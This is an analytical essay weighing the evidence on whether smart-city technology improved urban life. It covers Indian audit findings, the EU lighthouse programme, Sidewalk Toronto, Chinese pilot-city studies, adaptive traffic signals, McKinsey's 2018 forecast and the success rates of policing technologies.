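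India's Smart Cities Mission succeeded by the official measure, project completion. *Smart cities infrastructure* (2026), an answer to Parliament by the Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs, reports that cities had finished 7,790 of 8,064 projects, or 97%, by the end of March 2026. The full list was worth ₹164,811 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $20 billion. All 100 cities have a control centre, according to Kashmir Life's *Srinagar, Jammu Complete 282 of 288 Smart City Projects*, and Open's *Smart Cities* reports more than 84,000 cameras. But progress was uneven, and only 18 of the 100 cities had finished all their projects by the month the Mission ended, according to Down To Earth's *After a decade of its launch, only 18 out of 100 cities*.

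The Mission is only partly a test of technology. In 76 of the cities, city-wide projects, which included most of the technology, made up less than half of the total, according to Open. Much of the rest went on roads, markets, parks and pipes in one chosen district of each city.

#### Claims that life improved

The government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, evaluated the Mission in September 2025. According to the ministry, as quoted by Kashmir Life, the evaluation found "measurable improvements in urban liveability, mobility, public safety and environmental outcomes". The ministry's summary gives no figures for these improvements.

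The evaluation also came late. Parliament's Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs published its own review, *Smart Cities Mission*, in February 2024 and returned to the subject that December in *Action Taken by the Government on the recommendations*. When a member of the upper house asked about the committee's call for an outside assessment, the ministry replied that one had only recently begun (Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs, *Third Party Audit of Smart Cities Mission Projects*, 2025). The Mission closed eight weeks later. The ministry had also commissioned studies from universities. One of these, Ambika and Priyadarshini's *Impact Assessment Study of Indian Smart Cities*, examined local air quality and lists the Mission's own director and staff in its credits.

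The most striking numbers come from the State Bank of India, which is majority-owned by the government. Lokmat Times (2025) reports the bank's findings that air quality improved by 23% relative to other cities over six years, and that crime fell by 27% in participating cities. But LatestLY's *States that used funds under Smart Cities Mission witnessed sharp drop* reports that the bank's economists compared states rather than cities, setting those that had used more than 80% of their Mission money by 2021 against the rest.

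That design has two problems. States that spend their grants on time are probably better run, and may have better police for that reason, whatever their cities bought. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The 100 cities are home to fewer than one Indian in ten. Even if a state's smart cities accounted for a fifth of its recorded crime, ending all of it would lower the state's crime rate by only 20%. If the 27% is a state-wide figure, something else must account for much of it.

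Policy Circle's *Smart Cities Mission* mentions a reported 14% fall in crime in Nagpur after the city installed cameras. The fall is within the range that evaluations elsewhere have found, but a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the cameras caused it. The same article describes broken or locked facilities in Agra, which had won national awards for its programme, and escalators that don't run in hilly Shimla.

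#### What the auditors found

The best independent evidence comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, whose staff inspected equipment and read usage logs. The CAG's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* covers seven smart cities in the southern state of Karnataka up to June 2024. The cities had achieved 68 of their 135 goals and dropped 160 of the 544 projects they first planned.

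The auditors judged the usefulness of the smart systems "negligible", because the cities had not worked out what they needed, coordinated with other agencies, or asked the people who would use the technology before choosing it. The auditors' counts in the CAG's *Implementation of Projects and Monitoring* are more informative than this verdict.

| System | Installed or bought | Working or in use in mid-2024 |
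|---|---|---|
| GPS trackers on buses, Mangaluru | 35 | 8 |
| GPS trackers on waste vehicles, Mangaluru | 118 | 114 |
| GPS trackers in ambulances, Belagavi | 35 | 21 |
| Passenger displays in bus shelters, Mangaluru | 20 | none of the 5 inspected |
| Electronic tags for household waste collection, Belagavi | 112,704 | 62,894 to 81,923 |
| Electronic tags for household waste collection, Hubballi-Dharwad | 300,000 | 212,134 fitted to properties |

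Some of these systems did work. Mangaluru could track nearly all its waste vehicles, and all its ambulances and fire engines, on a map. The auditors sometimes overstate their case. They write that none of four cities had used its waste-tracking system, but their own figures show that workers in Belagavi scanned 56 to 73% of the tags. Collectors presumably had to reach a house to scan its tag, so even partial use could have helped the city find missed collections.

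The control centres depended on data that other agencies did not always supply. Hubballi-Dharwad built one to combine the city's information on one platform, but the police had not connected their cameras despite repeated letters, and the bus company had not supplied its routes or camera locations. The state government said that some departments' systems were not ready and others refused to share data for security reasons. Poor coordination also affected water pipes in Belagavi. The smart-city company laid 5.7 km of pipe under its new roads without consulting the engineers of the city's water project, and the pipe had the wrong pressure rating for that project. The water project then dug up other new roads to lay its own pipes.

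The auditors' most important finding about outcomes was that none of the consultants' impact studies, which covered 356 of 562 finished projects, measured results against the cities' original goals. Every city's proposal had included a baseline survey and a list of intended results that would have made this comparison possible. The state government replied that it was impractical to expect one mission to achieve all of its long-term goals, which may well be true but is also a reason not to have promised them.

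Other audits found similar problems. In Faridabad and Karnal, nearly 60% of the works started ran late, some by more than four years, and nobody carried out independent impact assessments, according to NewsDrum's *Over 60 per cent smart city projects delayed in Faridabad, Karnal*. DT Next's *Fund diversion, scrapped tech projects in Smart City Mission* reported in September 2026 that Chennai had dropped eight projects, several of them technology schemes. The CAG's *Performance Audit of Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun* is more favourable. The auditors credited the control centre with better management of traffic and safety incidents, praised the remote monitoring of the water supply, and concluded that the city had partially achieved the Mission's objectives. But three Dehradun schools had switched off ₹5.91 crore (about $700,000) of computers, interactive boards and cameras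 because they could not afford the electricity.

Auditors look for waste, so their reports probably make the Mission look worse than it is for a typical resident. But they show that a project can count towards the 97% while its equipment sits unused.

#### After the money stopped

Running a control centre costs ₹2–3 crore a year, or about $240,000 to $360,000, according to *Smart cities' command rooms face uncertainty* (Chatterjee, 2025). At that rate, centres in all 100 cities would cost at most ₹300 crore a year, less than 0.2% of the cost of the Mission's projects. Yet *Smart City Mission funds likely to run out by September* (Hindustan Times, July 2026) described the centres as under severe strain sixteen months after central funding ended.

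Srinagar has completed 157 of its 161 smart-city projects without solving its main problems. Ibrahim (2026), in *Srinagar’s Smart City project is 98% done*, reports that the city's flood defences, sewage and lake remain much as they were, and that a few hours of rain in July 2026 made this clear.

### Europe's lighthouse cities

The European Union ran a smaller programme with a more modest purpose. Between 2014 and 2020 it gave groups of cities roughly €18 million to €28 million per project, about €350 million to €400 million in all. "Lighthouse" cities tried out nearly market-ready technology, such as retrofitted apartment blocks, local energy networks, electric transport and data platforms. Other cities were then supposed to copy what worked.

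*Smart cities* (European Court of Auditors, 2023) found the EU's programme generally well designed and suited to cities' needs, but without quantitative indicators and targets for assessing its impact. The auditors also concluded, in the Court's published summary, that the programme had delivered tangible solutions, but that poor coordination with other EU schemes and funding sources might keep them from spreading. According to *Minutes of Meeting* (Chvala, 2024), an auditor who presented the findings acknowledged that they may be limited by the sample of 18 available projects.

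In its reply, the European Commission (2023) called the results good given the projects' complexity and length. The two bodies do not really disagree, since both describe what cities built. Without targets, neither can say how much energy or travel time the whole programme saved. The European Commission's *The State of European Smart Cities* (2024) does not fill this gap, because its stated purpose is to showcase models that other cities could adopt, which leaves out the failures.

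Copying the lighthouse cities would also be expensive. A press text from the European Court of Auditors cites an estimate that 100 cities averaging 100,000 people would need to invest €96 billion, or €9,600 per resident, to become climate-neutral by 2030. This is far more than the EU can provide.

### Sidewalk Toronto

A private investor can fill a funding gap. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district full of sensors on 12 acres of disused waterfront. The company proposed heated pavements, underground delivery robots and traffic signals that adapt to pedestrians.

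Opposition grew over who would own the data. Ann Cavoukian, a former provincial privacy commissioner advising the company, resigned in 2018 when she learned that other firms at the site would not have to strip identities from data when they collected it. A civil liberties group sued. Sidewalk Labs also asked for influence over a much larger area than the original 12 acres, and the agency refused. In May 2020 the company withdrew, saying that economic uncertainty had made the project impossible to keep viable without giving up core parts of the plan.

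The district was never built, so it can't show whether the technology would have worked. But the project showed that residents may object to being measured before any benefit appears, and that a private investor may need more land or data than a city will give. Either problem can stop a programme before it is finished, and evaluations of finished systems leave out such cases.

### China's pilot cities

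The studies reporting the largest citywide benefits come from China. China's housing ministry named 90 smart-city pilots in January 2013 and about 200 more by 2015, and the state-owned China Development Bank promised at least 80 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in credit. The ministry's criteria covered infrastructure, management, services and industry.

The large number of pilots and their different start dates seem to offer researchers an opportunity, and dozens of papers have used difference-in-differences to study them. Chu, Cheng and Yu (2021) found less industrial pollution in pilot cities, and Yu and Zhang (2019) found more efficient energy use. Other researchers report more patents or faster growth. The typical study uses official statistics for a couple of hundred cities. If a pollution index falls by 30 points in the pilot cities and by 22 in the others, researchers attribute the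 8-point difference to the programme.

The two groups may well not have moved in parallel without the programme. Cities applied to become pilots, provinces recommended them, and the ministry chose among them, so the pilots were probably not typical cities. China also introduced other policies at the same time, including low-carbon pilots, a broadband programme and, in 2013, a national plan against air pollution. The plan required the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to cut fine particles by 15 to 25% within about four years. If half of the pilots but only a quarter of the other cities were in those regions, and the plan lowered the index there by 20 points, the average index would fall by 5 points more in the pilots than in the other cities, even if the smart-city programme had no effect. That would account for most of the 8-point difference.

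Many papers repeat the analysis hundreds of times with randomly chosen cities in place of the pilots. The fake pilots show no effect, so the real result is unlikely to be luck. But the ministry did not choose the pilots at random. If it chose cities that were already about to become cleaner, the real pilots would still stand out from the fake ones.

Cities that join later can bias results in the other direction, because older versions of the method sometimes compare them with cities that are already pilots. If the programme improves the index by 2 points a year, a city that joined in 2013 and one that joined in 2015 will both improve by 2 points a year after 2015, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. Newer methods compare new pilots only with cities that are not yet pilots or never become pilots, so their results deserve more weight.

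The studies also rely on weak data. Only 37 of the first 90 pilots were whole prefecture-level cities, the unit for which most statistics exist. Fifty were districts or counties and three were towns, so researchers must either leave these places out or treat a whole city as a pilot when only part of it took part. Figures on industrial emissions depend heavily on reports from factories and local officials, so satellite measurements of air quality are more trustworthy. Patent counts measure output rather than quality of life, and they do so poorly because many Chinese cities paid people to file patents.

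Few of these studies report null results. That would be surprising even if the programme worked well, because some outcomes should be unaffected and some studies should be too small to detect an effect. The statistics are public, so a team can quickly test several outcomes and report only the one that changed, without having to register the others. An academic in China may also have little to gain from concluding that a national policy failed. The pilot cities probably improved faster than the rest, but these studies cannot establish how much of that was due to the programme. Ma and colleagues did more to isolate the effect of China's cameras.

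### Do adaptive traffic signals shorten journeys?

Adaptive traffic signals avoid many of these difficulties. They do one thing, the mechanism is clear, and drivers notice the result within minutes. While an ordinary signal follows a timetable that engineers set from old traffic counts, an adaptive one detects arriving vehicles, estimates the queues, and gives more green time to the side that needs it.

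A standard formula shows where the gain comes from. If a signal repeats every C seconds and is red for R of them, the average wait per car is about

R² / (2C(1 − v/s))

where v is the number of cars arriving per hour and s is the number that could pass in an hour of continuous green. A car meets a red light with probability R/C and then waits R/2 on average, and the last term allows for the queue that has to clear.

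A hypothetical junction has a 90-second signal cycle split evenly between a main road, where 450 cars arrive an hour, and a side road, where 150 do. Either road can clear 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green. Main-road drivers wait 15 seconds on average and side-road drivers 12. Moving 10 seconds of green to the main road cuts its drivers' average wait by 40%, to 9 seconds, and raises the side-road wait to 18. Total waiting falls by about 20%, so an evaluator who drives a test car only along the main road will report about twice the overall percentage reduction.

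| Evidence | Setting | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by University of Toronto researchers (2013) | 59 junctions in a model of downtown Toronto | 27 to 39% less delay at junctions |
| Field test by the Carnegie Mellon team that built the Surtrac system | 9 junctions in Pittsburgh, 2012 | About 40% less waiting and 25% shorter journeys |
| Company figure for Google's Green Light, which suggests better timings to engineers | Early trials in several cities | Up to 30% fewer stops |
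| US Federal Highway Administration's summary of field experience | Roads across the United States | Journeys a little over 10% shorter on average, and 50% or more where timings were badly out of date |

The gains are smaller on ordinary roads than in models and developers' own tests, partly because some figures measure time spent waiting at lights and others measure whole journeys. If drivers spend a quarter of a journey waiting at lights, a 40% cut in waiting shortens the journey by 10%. The highway agency's average is therefore compatible with a large cut in waiting at the junction.

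The range in the last row matters more, because it shows how much the benefit depends on the old timetable. If a city has not adjusted its signals for fifteen years, an adaptive system gets credit for improvements that an engineer with new traffic counts could have made for much less money. The fair comparison is with a freshly updated timetable, and adaptive signals have a smaller advantage over that. The advantage should be largest where traffic is unpredictable, such as near a stadium, and smallest at junctions so congested that every approach needs more green time.

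The congestion rankings that companies cite are weaker evidence. Alibaba, whose City Brain software controlled traffic signals in Hangzhou, pointed to the city's fall from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities. A city can fall in such a ranking because congestion got worse elsewhere, and Hangzhou was also building metro lines.

The cut of about 10% in journey times from adaptive traffic signals is among the best-supported benefits of any smart-city programme. How long it lasts is less certain. Economists have found that when American cities build more highway, driving rises almost in proportion. Faster signals could attract extra drivers in the same way, though the effect of a 10% gain should be modest. Cities could cheaply measure both the time saved and any extra traffic by running the adaptive system in randomly chosen weeks and an updated signal timetable in the others.

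Karnataka's technical committee told the city of Shivamogga to use thermal cameras for its adaptive traffic signals. The city bought radar instead, which the auditors say cost ₹2.75 crore (about $330,000) more than a camera-based system like the one in nearby Tumakuru. The audit did not measure how long people waited at the lights.

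## How did an earlier forecast of smart-city benefits turn out?

In June 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, published *Smart cities: Digital solutions for a more livable future*, which estimated what smart-city technology could do for residents by 2025. The report considered only technology that already existed. It is one of the few numerical forecasts of better city life whose target date has passed.

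McKinsey estimated that assaults, robberies, burglaries and car thefts could fall by 30 to 40%, and deaths from homicide, road traffic and fires by 8 to 10%. Emergency services could arrive 20 to 35% sooner, and commutes could be 15 to 20% shorter. McKinsey summarized its findings as improvements of 10 to 30% in some key quality-of-life indicators, so its crime estimate was more optimistic than its summary.

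According to slides that McKinsey's Sarah Tucker-Ray presented in 2020, these percentages could mean 4,000 to 20,000 fewer crimes and 10 to 150 fewer deaths a year in a metropolitan area of two million people. The ranges are wide mainly because some cities start out much more dangerous than others. A 10% cut in deaths saves 150 lives only if there are 1,500 such deaths a year, or 75 per 100,000 people, a rate that only a very dangerous city would have.

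### How McKinsey reached its numbers

The team started with about 60 applications, including smart parking, water meters and gunshot detection. It collected cases with reported effects, used them to assume how much each application could achieve, and asked experts to check the assumptions. It then applied them to three sample cities: a rich one with a large metro, like New York, a middle-income one dependent on big buses, like Rio de Janeiro, and a poor one dependent on minibuses, like Lagos.

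The team also had to assume how widely cities and residents would use each application, and chose a level it called "aspirational but realistic". It then adjusted for overlap, because two applications can prevent the same crime.

To illustrate these steps with invented numbers, suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year. One application prevents 15% of burglaries where the police use it, and they use it in places with 60% of the city's burglaries, so it prevents 900. Another prevents 10% of the burglaries it reaches, and it reaches half of the remaining 9,100, so it prevents 455. Together they prevent 1,355, or about 14%. But if the second application mostly catches burglars whom the first would have caught, the total stays close to 900.

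This is a sensible way to build a forecast, and more transparent than the single sentence about safe cities in *AI 2027*. But if the 15% and the 10% come from unreliable studies, careful assumptions about adoption and overlap won't make the forecast reliable.

### The early evidence on crime

One of the cases behind the crime estimate was Santa Cruz, California, which began using PredPol's software in 2011 and compared its crime figures before and after. Such comparisons were common in the early years of predictive policing. Police Magazine reported that crime fell by 10% in 90 days in the two Atlanta districts that first used PredPol, and by 19% once the whole city had it. Covington, Georgia, reported that serious crime fell by nearly 20% in one year with another company's software. Lancaster, California, reported a crime rate 35% below its 2007 benchmark after adopting IBM software.

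In Atlanta, the evidence got weaker as the programme grew. When only two districts had the software, the other four offered a rough comparison. Once the whole city adopted it, that comparison was gone, so the 19% figure, though more impressive, is less informative. Lancaster's benchmark has a similar problem, because crime fell across the United States in the years after 2007.

Collecting successful cases also introduces a bias. Suppose 100 police forces buy software that has no effect on crime, and crime in each area changes for other reasons, with a mean change of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ten forces with the largest falls will see an average drop of about 18%. If magazines and the vendor's website feature only those ten, a researcher who gathers the published cases will conclude that the software cuts crime by nearly a fifth, and experts who know the same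 cases may agree.

McKinsey acknowledged some of these problems. It warned that data on safety were scarce and that technology would not erase crime. It described the reductions as what cities could achieve if they used a range of applications "to their maximum effect". It also cautioned that data-driven policing must not criminalise particular neighbourhoods.

It would also be unfair to judge the 2018 estimates against later studies, such as the 2020 Philadelphia trial of predictive policing and the large 2024 studies of gunshot sensors in Chicago and Kansas City. But by 2018 researchers had already published the Shreveport trial and the trials of car-park cameras and plate-reader patrols, none of which found that the technology significantly reduced crime. A forecaster who gave randomised trials more weight than before-and-after figures would have chosen lower numbers.

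### How the estimate lost its conditions

Other organisations soon repeated the crime estimate with fewer conditions. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), published the same month, Robert Muggah wrote that data-driven tools could lower crime "by as much as 40%", but added that they were not a panacea. Muggah co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank that developed a crime-forecasting tool called CrimeRadar. On its page about the tool, the institute gives the same 40% figure for crime mapping and prediction systems alone.

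Deloitte's *Surveillance and Predictive Policing Through AI* repeats the range of 30 to 40% as something that "smart technologies such as AI" could achieve. Sand Tech, a technology company, states on its website that predictive policing can cut crime by up to 40%. McKinsey had estimated how much many applications together, including home security systems that households buy for themselves, might reduce four types of crime. Sand Tech applies the top of that range to one product and to crime in general.

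These pages repeated one estimate, which drew on cases like Santa Cruz. A city official who read several of them might mistakenly think that several organisations had reached the same result independently.

### The estimate beside the measured effects

The table shows how four of the police tools in McKinsey's crime estimate performed in evaluations. The middle column gives the most favourable result for each tool, and the last gives the result of a larger or stricter test.

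| Tool in McKinsey's estimate | Most favourable result | Larger or stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Smart surveillance | 48% fewer calls about violence in Newark, with an extra camera operator and dedicated patrol cars | 13% less crime on average across 76 camera evaluations, with no clear effect on violence |
| Gunshot detection | 46% fewer gun assaults in a small part of Cincinnati | No significant change in the number of people shot in Chicago or Kansas City |
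| Predictive policing | 7.4% less crime in Los Angeles, in a trial that did not randomise patrol time | No significant difference in property crime in Shreveport |
| Crime mapping | Noteworthy falls in 62 of 78 tests of hot spots policing | A small average effect, and a smaller one in randomised trials |

Two of the results in the middle column exceed 40%, but they come from small areas, while McKinsey's estimate of 30 to 40% was for whole cities. If five tools had equal effects and never prevented the same crime twice, each would have to cut citywide crime by 7 to 10% to reach that total. Hot spots policing has the best evidence in the table, but police can do it with an ordinary map.

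On generous assumptions, the evidence supports a fall in car theft of about 20%. If cameras cover the places where a quarter of car thefts happen and prevent 14% of thefts there, the average for vehicle crime in the large review, they reduce car theft across the city by 3.5%. The estimate combines this with the full 7.4% from Los Angeles and the 11% fall in vehicle thefts that a recent working paper found after police installed fixed plate readers, and it assumes that none of these effects overlap.

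For assaults the same calculation gives about 1%, because cameras reduced violence by only about 5% in the places they covered. The Los Angeles trial dealt with burglary and car crime, and gunshot sensors add nothing measurable. Sending officers to hot spots would add something to both totals, and home security, which the table leaves out, might too. Even so, the evidence supports perhaps half of McKinsey's estimate for car theft and very little of it for violence.

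The response-time estimate did better. McKinsey thought that a city with an average response time of eight minutes could cut it by almost two. Gunshot sensors cut police response times by about two minutes in Kansas City but by only ten seconds in Chicago, where the extra alerts also took up officers' time and delayed responses to other emergencies. An estimate that adds up the benefits of each application can easily miss such delays.

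McKinsey's estimate for traffic signals holds up best. It was that they could shorten the average commute by more than 5% in developing cities where most people travel by bus. American field experience suggests that adaptive signals shorten journeys by about 10% on the roads that have them. If half of a typical commute is on such roads, the whole commute becomes 5% shorter. Most of the bus passengers in McKinsey's estimate live in cities very different from American ones, so the comparison is rough, but an effect of that size is plausible.

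The full estimate of 15 to 20% shorter commutes is harder to test because it depends on many other things, including live transit information, parking apps and congestion pricing, a charge for driving at busy times or in busy places. Congestion pricing works by changing prices, and would be a policy even without the cameras that enforce it. McKinsey's example of cleaner air is ambiguous in the same way. McKinsey credited Beijing with cutting deadly pollutants by roughly 20% in less than a year by tracking their sources closely and regulating traffic and construction accordingly. The sensors may have shown officials where to act, but the pollution fell because of the restrictions.

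### Can technology take credit for the fall in American crime?

Someone defending McKinsey's 2018 estimate could point to the recent fall in crime. *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing* (Battistin, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, showing that homicides fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, to nearly the lowest rate in 125 years. Gun assaults fell by 22% and carjackings by 43%, and violent crime is now below its pre-pandemic level. American cities had bought a lot of police technology by then, and these falls are about as large as those McKinsey thought possible.

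But many other things changed too. Democrats credit the 2021 federal stimulus, which supported local services. Progressives credit community violence-prevention programmes, and Republicans credit federal agents in the cities. Battistin and colleagues consider all of these explanations inconclusive, because a national trend has too many possible causes to separate. The case for technology is also inconclusive, and timing is a particular problem for it. Many cities already had cameras, plate readers and gunshot sensors when violence surged in 2020 and 2021, so crediting these tools with the later fall requires explaining why they started working only then.

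Even if a city bought the whole package in 2022 and had 35% less crime by 2025, that would not prove McKinsey right. If similar cities without the package had 30% less crime, the package reduced crime by only about 7%. Critics could have made the opposite mistake in 2020 and 2021, when crime rose nearly everywhere, by concluding that useful tools had failed.

Even one city's crime figures can be hard to explain. In Washington, D.C., crime peaked in the summer of 2023 and then fell sharply, and by the end of 2025 murders were down by nearly half. Meanwhile, the number of officers available for patrol had dropped from about 1,800 in 2018 to about 1,300, and police numbers fell most in many of the neighbourhoods where crime had risen most. Battistin and colleagues attribute the fall in crime to a change in what the remaining officers did, because arrests shifted towards drug sweeps, traffic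 operations and warrants, and the police solved a larger share of crimes.

Their explanation is plausible, but part of the fall may have happened anyway. Washington's crime rate followed the national trend closely until 2022, then rose far above it, and by early 2026 had come back towards the national average. Unusual peaks tend to fade whatever the police do. Arrests also measure police activity, not its effect on crime, and the shift in arrests coincided with other changes, including the end of a social-media craze for stealing certain cars.

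The city's gunshot sensors also recorded much less gunfire, and by late 2025 their counts were the lowest in years. This is evidence that the fall was real, since sensors count shots whether or not anyone calls the police. It doesn't suggest that the sensors caused the fall, because Washington had them long before the 2023 surge, and homicides in Chicago kept falling after that city switched its sensors off.

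In August 2025 the federal government sent about 2,000 National Guard troops to Washington, which more than doubled the number of people in uniform on the streets within a week. Because the deployment was sudden, its effect is easier to separate from the existing trend than that of a gradual change in policing. Battistin and colleagues estimate that it reduced opportunistic property crime by 24% in the first six months and had no measurable effect on violent crime.

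The deployment is a useful comparison for surveillance because cameras are also meant to deter people who think someone is watching. Thousands of visible soldiers reduced property crime less than McKinsey hoped its applications would, and had no detectable effect on violence. The comparison is limited because the troops could not arrest anyone, and commanders placed them mostly in tourist, shopping and transit areas instead of the most violent neighbourhoods. A camera network could cover those neighbourhoods day and night. Still, the results match the camera evaluations, which found that cameras reduced theft from cars but mostly did not reduce fights.

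### Which parts of the forecast can anyone grade?

The 30 to 40% estimate can't simply be called wrong, because it applied only if cities used the technology to its full potential, and they did not. The 2020 slides scored 50 cities on how many applications they had introduced. Across five areas of city life, the average score ranged from 32 to 60% of the maximum. The slides also said that smart cities had "frequently fallen short of outsized expectations", but repeated the crime estimate unchanged.

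The assumption about adoption can also be tested, and it looks too high. India gave 100 cities money and nearly ten years, but auditors still found that Mangaluru was using only 8 of its 35 bus trackers. A forecast of what technology could do if everyone used it well can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what residents will get, because much of the benefit depends on people using it well.

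McKinsey's estimates for individual tools are easier to check, and most of the errors were overestimates. It was too optimistic about crime, particularly violence, and about right on traffic signals, where engineers could calculate the gain and measure it on the road. Its estimate of an 8 to 10% reduction in deaths remains untested. Even a city that achieved the full reduction would struggle to prove it, because deaths from homicide and traffic can change by more than that from one year to the next.

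Some evidence points the other way. Many trials were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and most tested tools from before 2018. London police now get far more accurate face recognition alerts than they did in their early trials, and the Chinese study of whole cities suggests that dense camera networks may deter crime in ways that a few cameras cannot. These results make it more likely that 2026 technology could deliver part of what McKinsey expected from 2018 technology, but they would not vindicate the original estimate, which was about the older tools.

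## How often did better technology produce a measured benefit?

McKinsey based its crime estimate on schemes that had reported good results. A base rate must also include the failures, and it depends on the rules for which evaluations to include and what counts as a success. Anyone who already knows the results when writing those rules can bias the rate unintentionally, so the rate also appears below under stricter and looser rules.

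### The counting rules

A case is one technology in one place, or one programme if a study covers many cities. A scheme that several teams studied counts as one case.

An evaluation qualifies if it compared places that had the system with places that did not, and tested whether the difference was bigger than chance would produce. This excludes the before-and-after figures from Santa Cruz, Croydon and Nagpur, as well as PredPol's trial in Atlanta, which covered only two police zones. Before-and-after figures count only for adaptive traffic signals, because journey times change as soon as the signal timings do, which leaves little room for other causes.

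A success is a statistically significant improvement in an outcome, such as fewer crimes, fewer people shot or shorter journeys. Arrests, recovered guns, quicker responses and solved cases are outputs, so they don't count as successes.

Mixed results are the hardest to score. In Piza's study of Newark's cameras, only car theft fell. CEBCP lists the study under "Mixed effects", while CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective". Here, a case is mixed if only some of the intended outcomes improved, or if something other than the technology could easily explain the improvement. Mixed cases don't count as successes in the main version.

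This count excludes hot spots policing and Cardiff's use of hospital records because neither needs new technology, although including Cardiff would have added a success. It also excludes the State Bank of India's favourable figures because the bank's economists compared states rather than the cities that had received the money.

### The count

For cameras, the count uses the 71 evaluations in the 2019 review that have a tally by setting. The other technologies supply 22 cases.

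| Technology | Did the capability improve? | Did the output improve? | Did the outcome improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras (71 cases) | Yes | A little: police in Dallas solved slightly more thefts near cameras | 19 successes |
| Gunshot sensors (8) | Yes, they detect far more gunfire than residents report | Mostly: police arrived sooner and found more evidence, but solved no more shootings | 2 successes, 3 mixed, 3 failures |
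| Plate readers (3) | Yes | Yes in Mesa, with more arrests and recovered cars | 1 success, 2 failures |
| Face recognition (1) | Yes | Yes, judging by arrests in London | 1 success |
| Crime forecasts (8) | Yes, where researchers compared them with analysts | Sometimes: more arrests in Milan, but many patrols elsewhere never reached the predicted places | 5 mixed, 3 failures |
| Citywide smart-city programmes (1) | Partly | Partly, since much of the equipment in India went unused | 1 mixed |
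| Adaptive traffic signals (1) | Yes | Yes, green time follows the queues | 1 success |

The five successes outside cameras are the gunshot sensors in Winston-Salem and Cincinnati, the fixed plate readers in the 2026 working paper, face recognition in the study of 268 American cities, and adaptive signals. The nine mixed cases include Kansas City and St. Louis, where residents made fewer calls about gunfire but the number of people shot did not fall. Three cities that used risk terrain maps are also mixed cases because the police's partners took other measures there. China's smart-city pilots are mixed because the ministry chose the cities.

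Better technology produced a measured benefit in 5 of 22 cases (23%) and 19 of 71 (27%). Together that is 24 of 93, or about one in four. Nearly all the systems could do something better than police or engineers could before, so the cases without a measured benefit mostly fell short at a later stage.

The rate for the 22 systems is imprecise. Even if they were a random sample of all such systems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, and they are better described as the systems with the best-known evaluations. The evidence on cameras is firmer. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, a review of police tools, notes that researchers have studied cameras more systematically than any other technology it covers.

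### Why 19 in 71 and a 13% reduction are both right

The College of Policing reports significant reductions in 5 of 8 evaluations in car parks, 5 of 16 in residential areas, 2 of 10 in housing complexes and none of 4 on public transport. For town and city centres, it reports decreases in 7 of 33 studies and increases in three, without saying whether they were significant. They almost certainly were, since otherwise the other 23 studies would all have had to find no change at all. The three increases also match the summary's count of three significant increases across all 76 studies.

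In total, 19 of 71 evaluations succeeded. The remaining five, which Gaffney and colleagues list as "other" settings, have no tally. The success rate across all 76 would be 25% if none of those five succeeded and 32% if all of them did.

Yet the same review found that crime was 13% lower on average with cameras. Counting successes shows how often evaluators could distinguish a benefit from chance. Pooling the studies estimates the average size of the effect, and a small study can contribute to that estimate even if its own result isn't statistically significant.

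If every camera scheme cut crime by 13%, the chance that an evaluation would detect this would depend on how many crimes it covered. The table assumes that crimes are independent, that the camera area and the comparison area start with the same number of crimes, and that evaluators follow both areas for equal periods before and after the cameras are installed.

| Crimes in each area before installation | Chance of a significant reduction |
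|---|---|
| 20 (the review's minimum) | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 28% |
| 1,500 | 75% |

So if each evaluation had about 400 crimes per area, a success rate of 27% would be consistent with cameras that worked everywhere.

The 13% average would also be consistent with cameras that worked in only a few places. If a fifth of schemes halved crime and the rest had no effect, the average reduction, calculated with the ratios the review uses, would also be 13%. The large differences between studies make a uniform effect unlikely, so the real pattern is probably closer to this example, though less extreme.

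Either way, chance does not explain the 19 successes. If cameras had no effect, chance would produce about two significant reductions in 71 studies and about two significant increases, close to the three increases that evaluators found.

A city deciding whether to buy cameras should use the pooled figure to estimate the likely size of the benefit, preferably the one for its type of place. A forecaster estimating how often a promising technology leads to a demonstrable improvement needs the success rate. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular city's cameras will work, because a scheme can help even if no one can prove it.

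Averaging across crimes can also hide successes. The trade-press article *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* explains that many of the 76 studies reported several types of crime and that the reviewers averaged the results. A camera that cut car theft but not assaults could therefore show no significant effect overall.

Four camera evaluations from Colombia, Uruguay, China and Taiwan fall outside the review. Three found that crime fell and one had mixed results, so adding them would raise the rate to 22 of 75, or 29%. But favourable studies are easier to find than unremarkable ones, so this figure is less reliable than the rate from a systematic search.

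### What makes the rate too low or too high?

Low statistical power makes the rate too low, as the camera table shows. Benefits that spread can also hide a success, because a comparison area next door shares some of the benefit and the cameras look less effective. According to a table of reviews from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 15 of the 50 camera studies that looked at nearby areas found evidence of benefits there.

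Publication bias works in the other direction. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, cites an estimate from economics that statistically significant results are over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. She also cites an anonymous survey of quantitative criminologists in which 43% said they had left out null results and 39% said they had changed an analysis after it came out insignificant.

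The economics figure can't apply to cameras. The review includes 52 evaluations that found no significant reduction. If there were 30 unpublished studies for each of these, only about 1% of all camera studies would have succeeded, which is less than chance alone would produce. Weaker publication bias is plausible. If evaluators published every success but only half of the other studies, another 52 studies would be unpublished, and the true success rate would be 19 of 123, or 15%.

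Reviews of police tactics have found only modest signs that studies showing a benefit are more likely to be published. In *Police stops to reduce crime*, published studies showed a 7% larger reduction in crime than unpublished ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* found a smaller average effect in journal articles (0.156 standard deviations) than in unpublished studies (0.199). Of the 21 unpublished studies, 13 were entries for a policing award, and police departments tend to enter projects that went well. Adding unpublished studies to a review therefore corrects for publication bias only if the people who wrote them had no reason to show a success.

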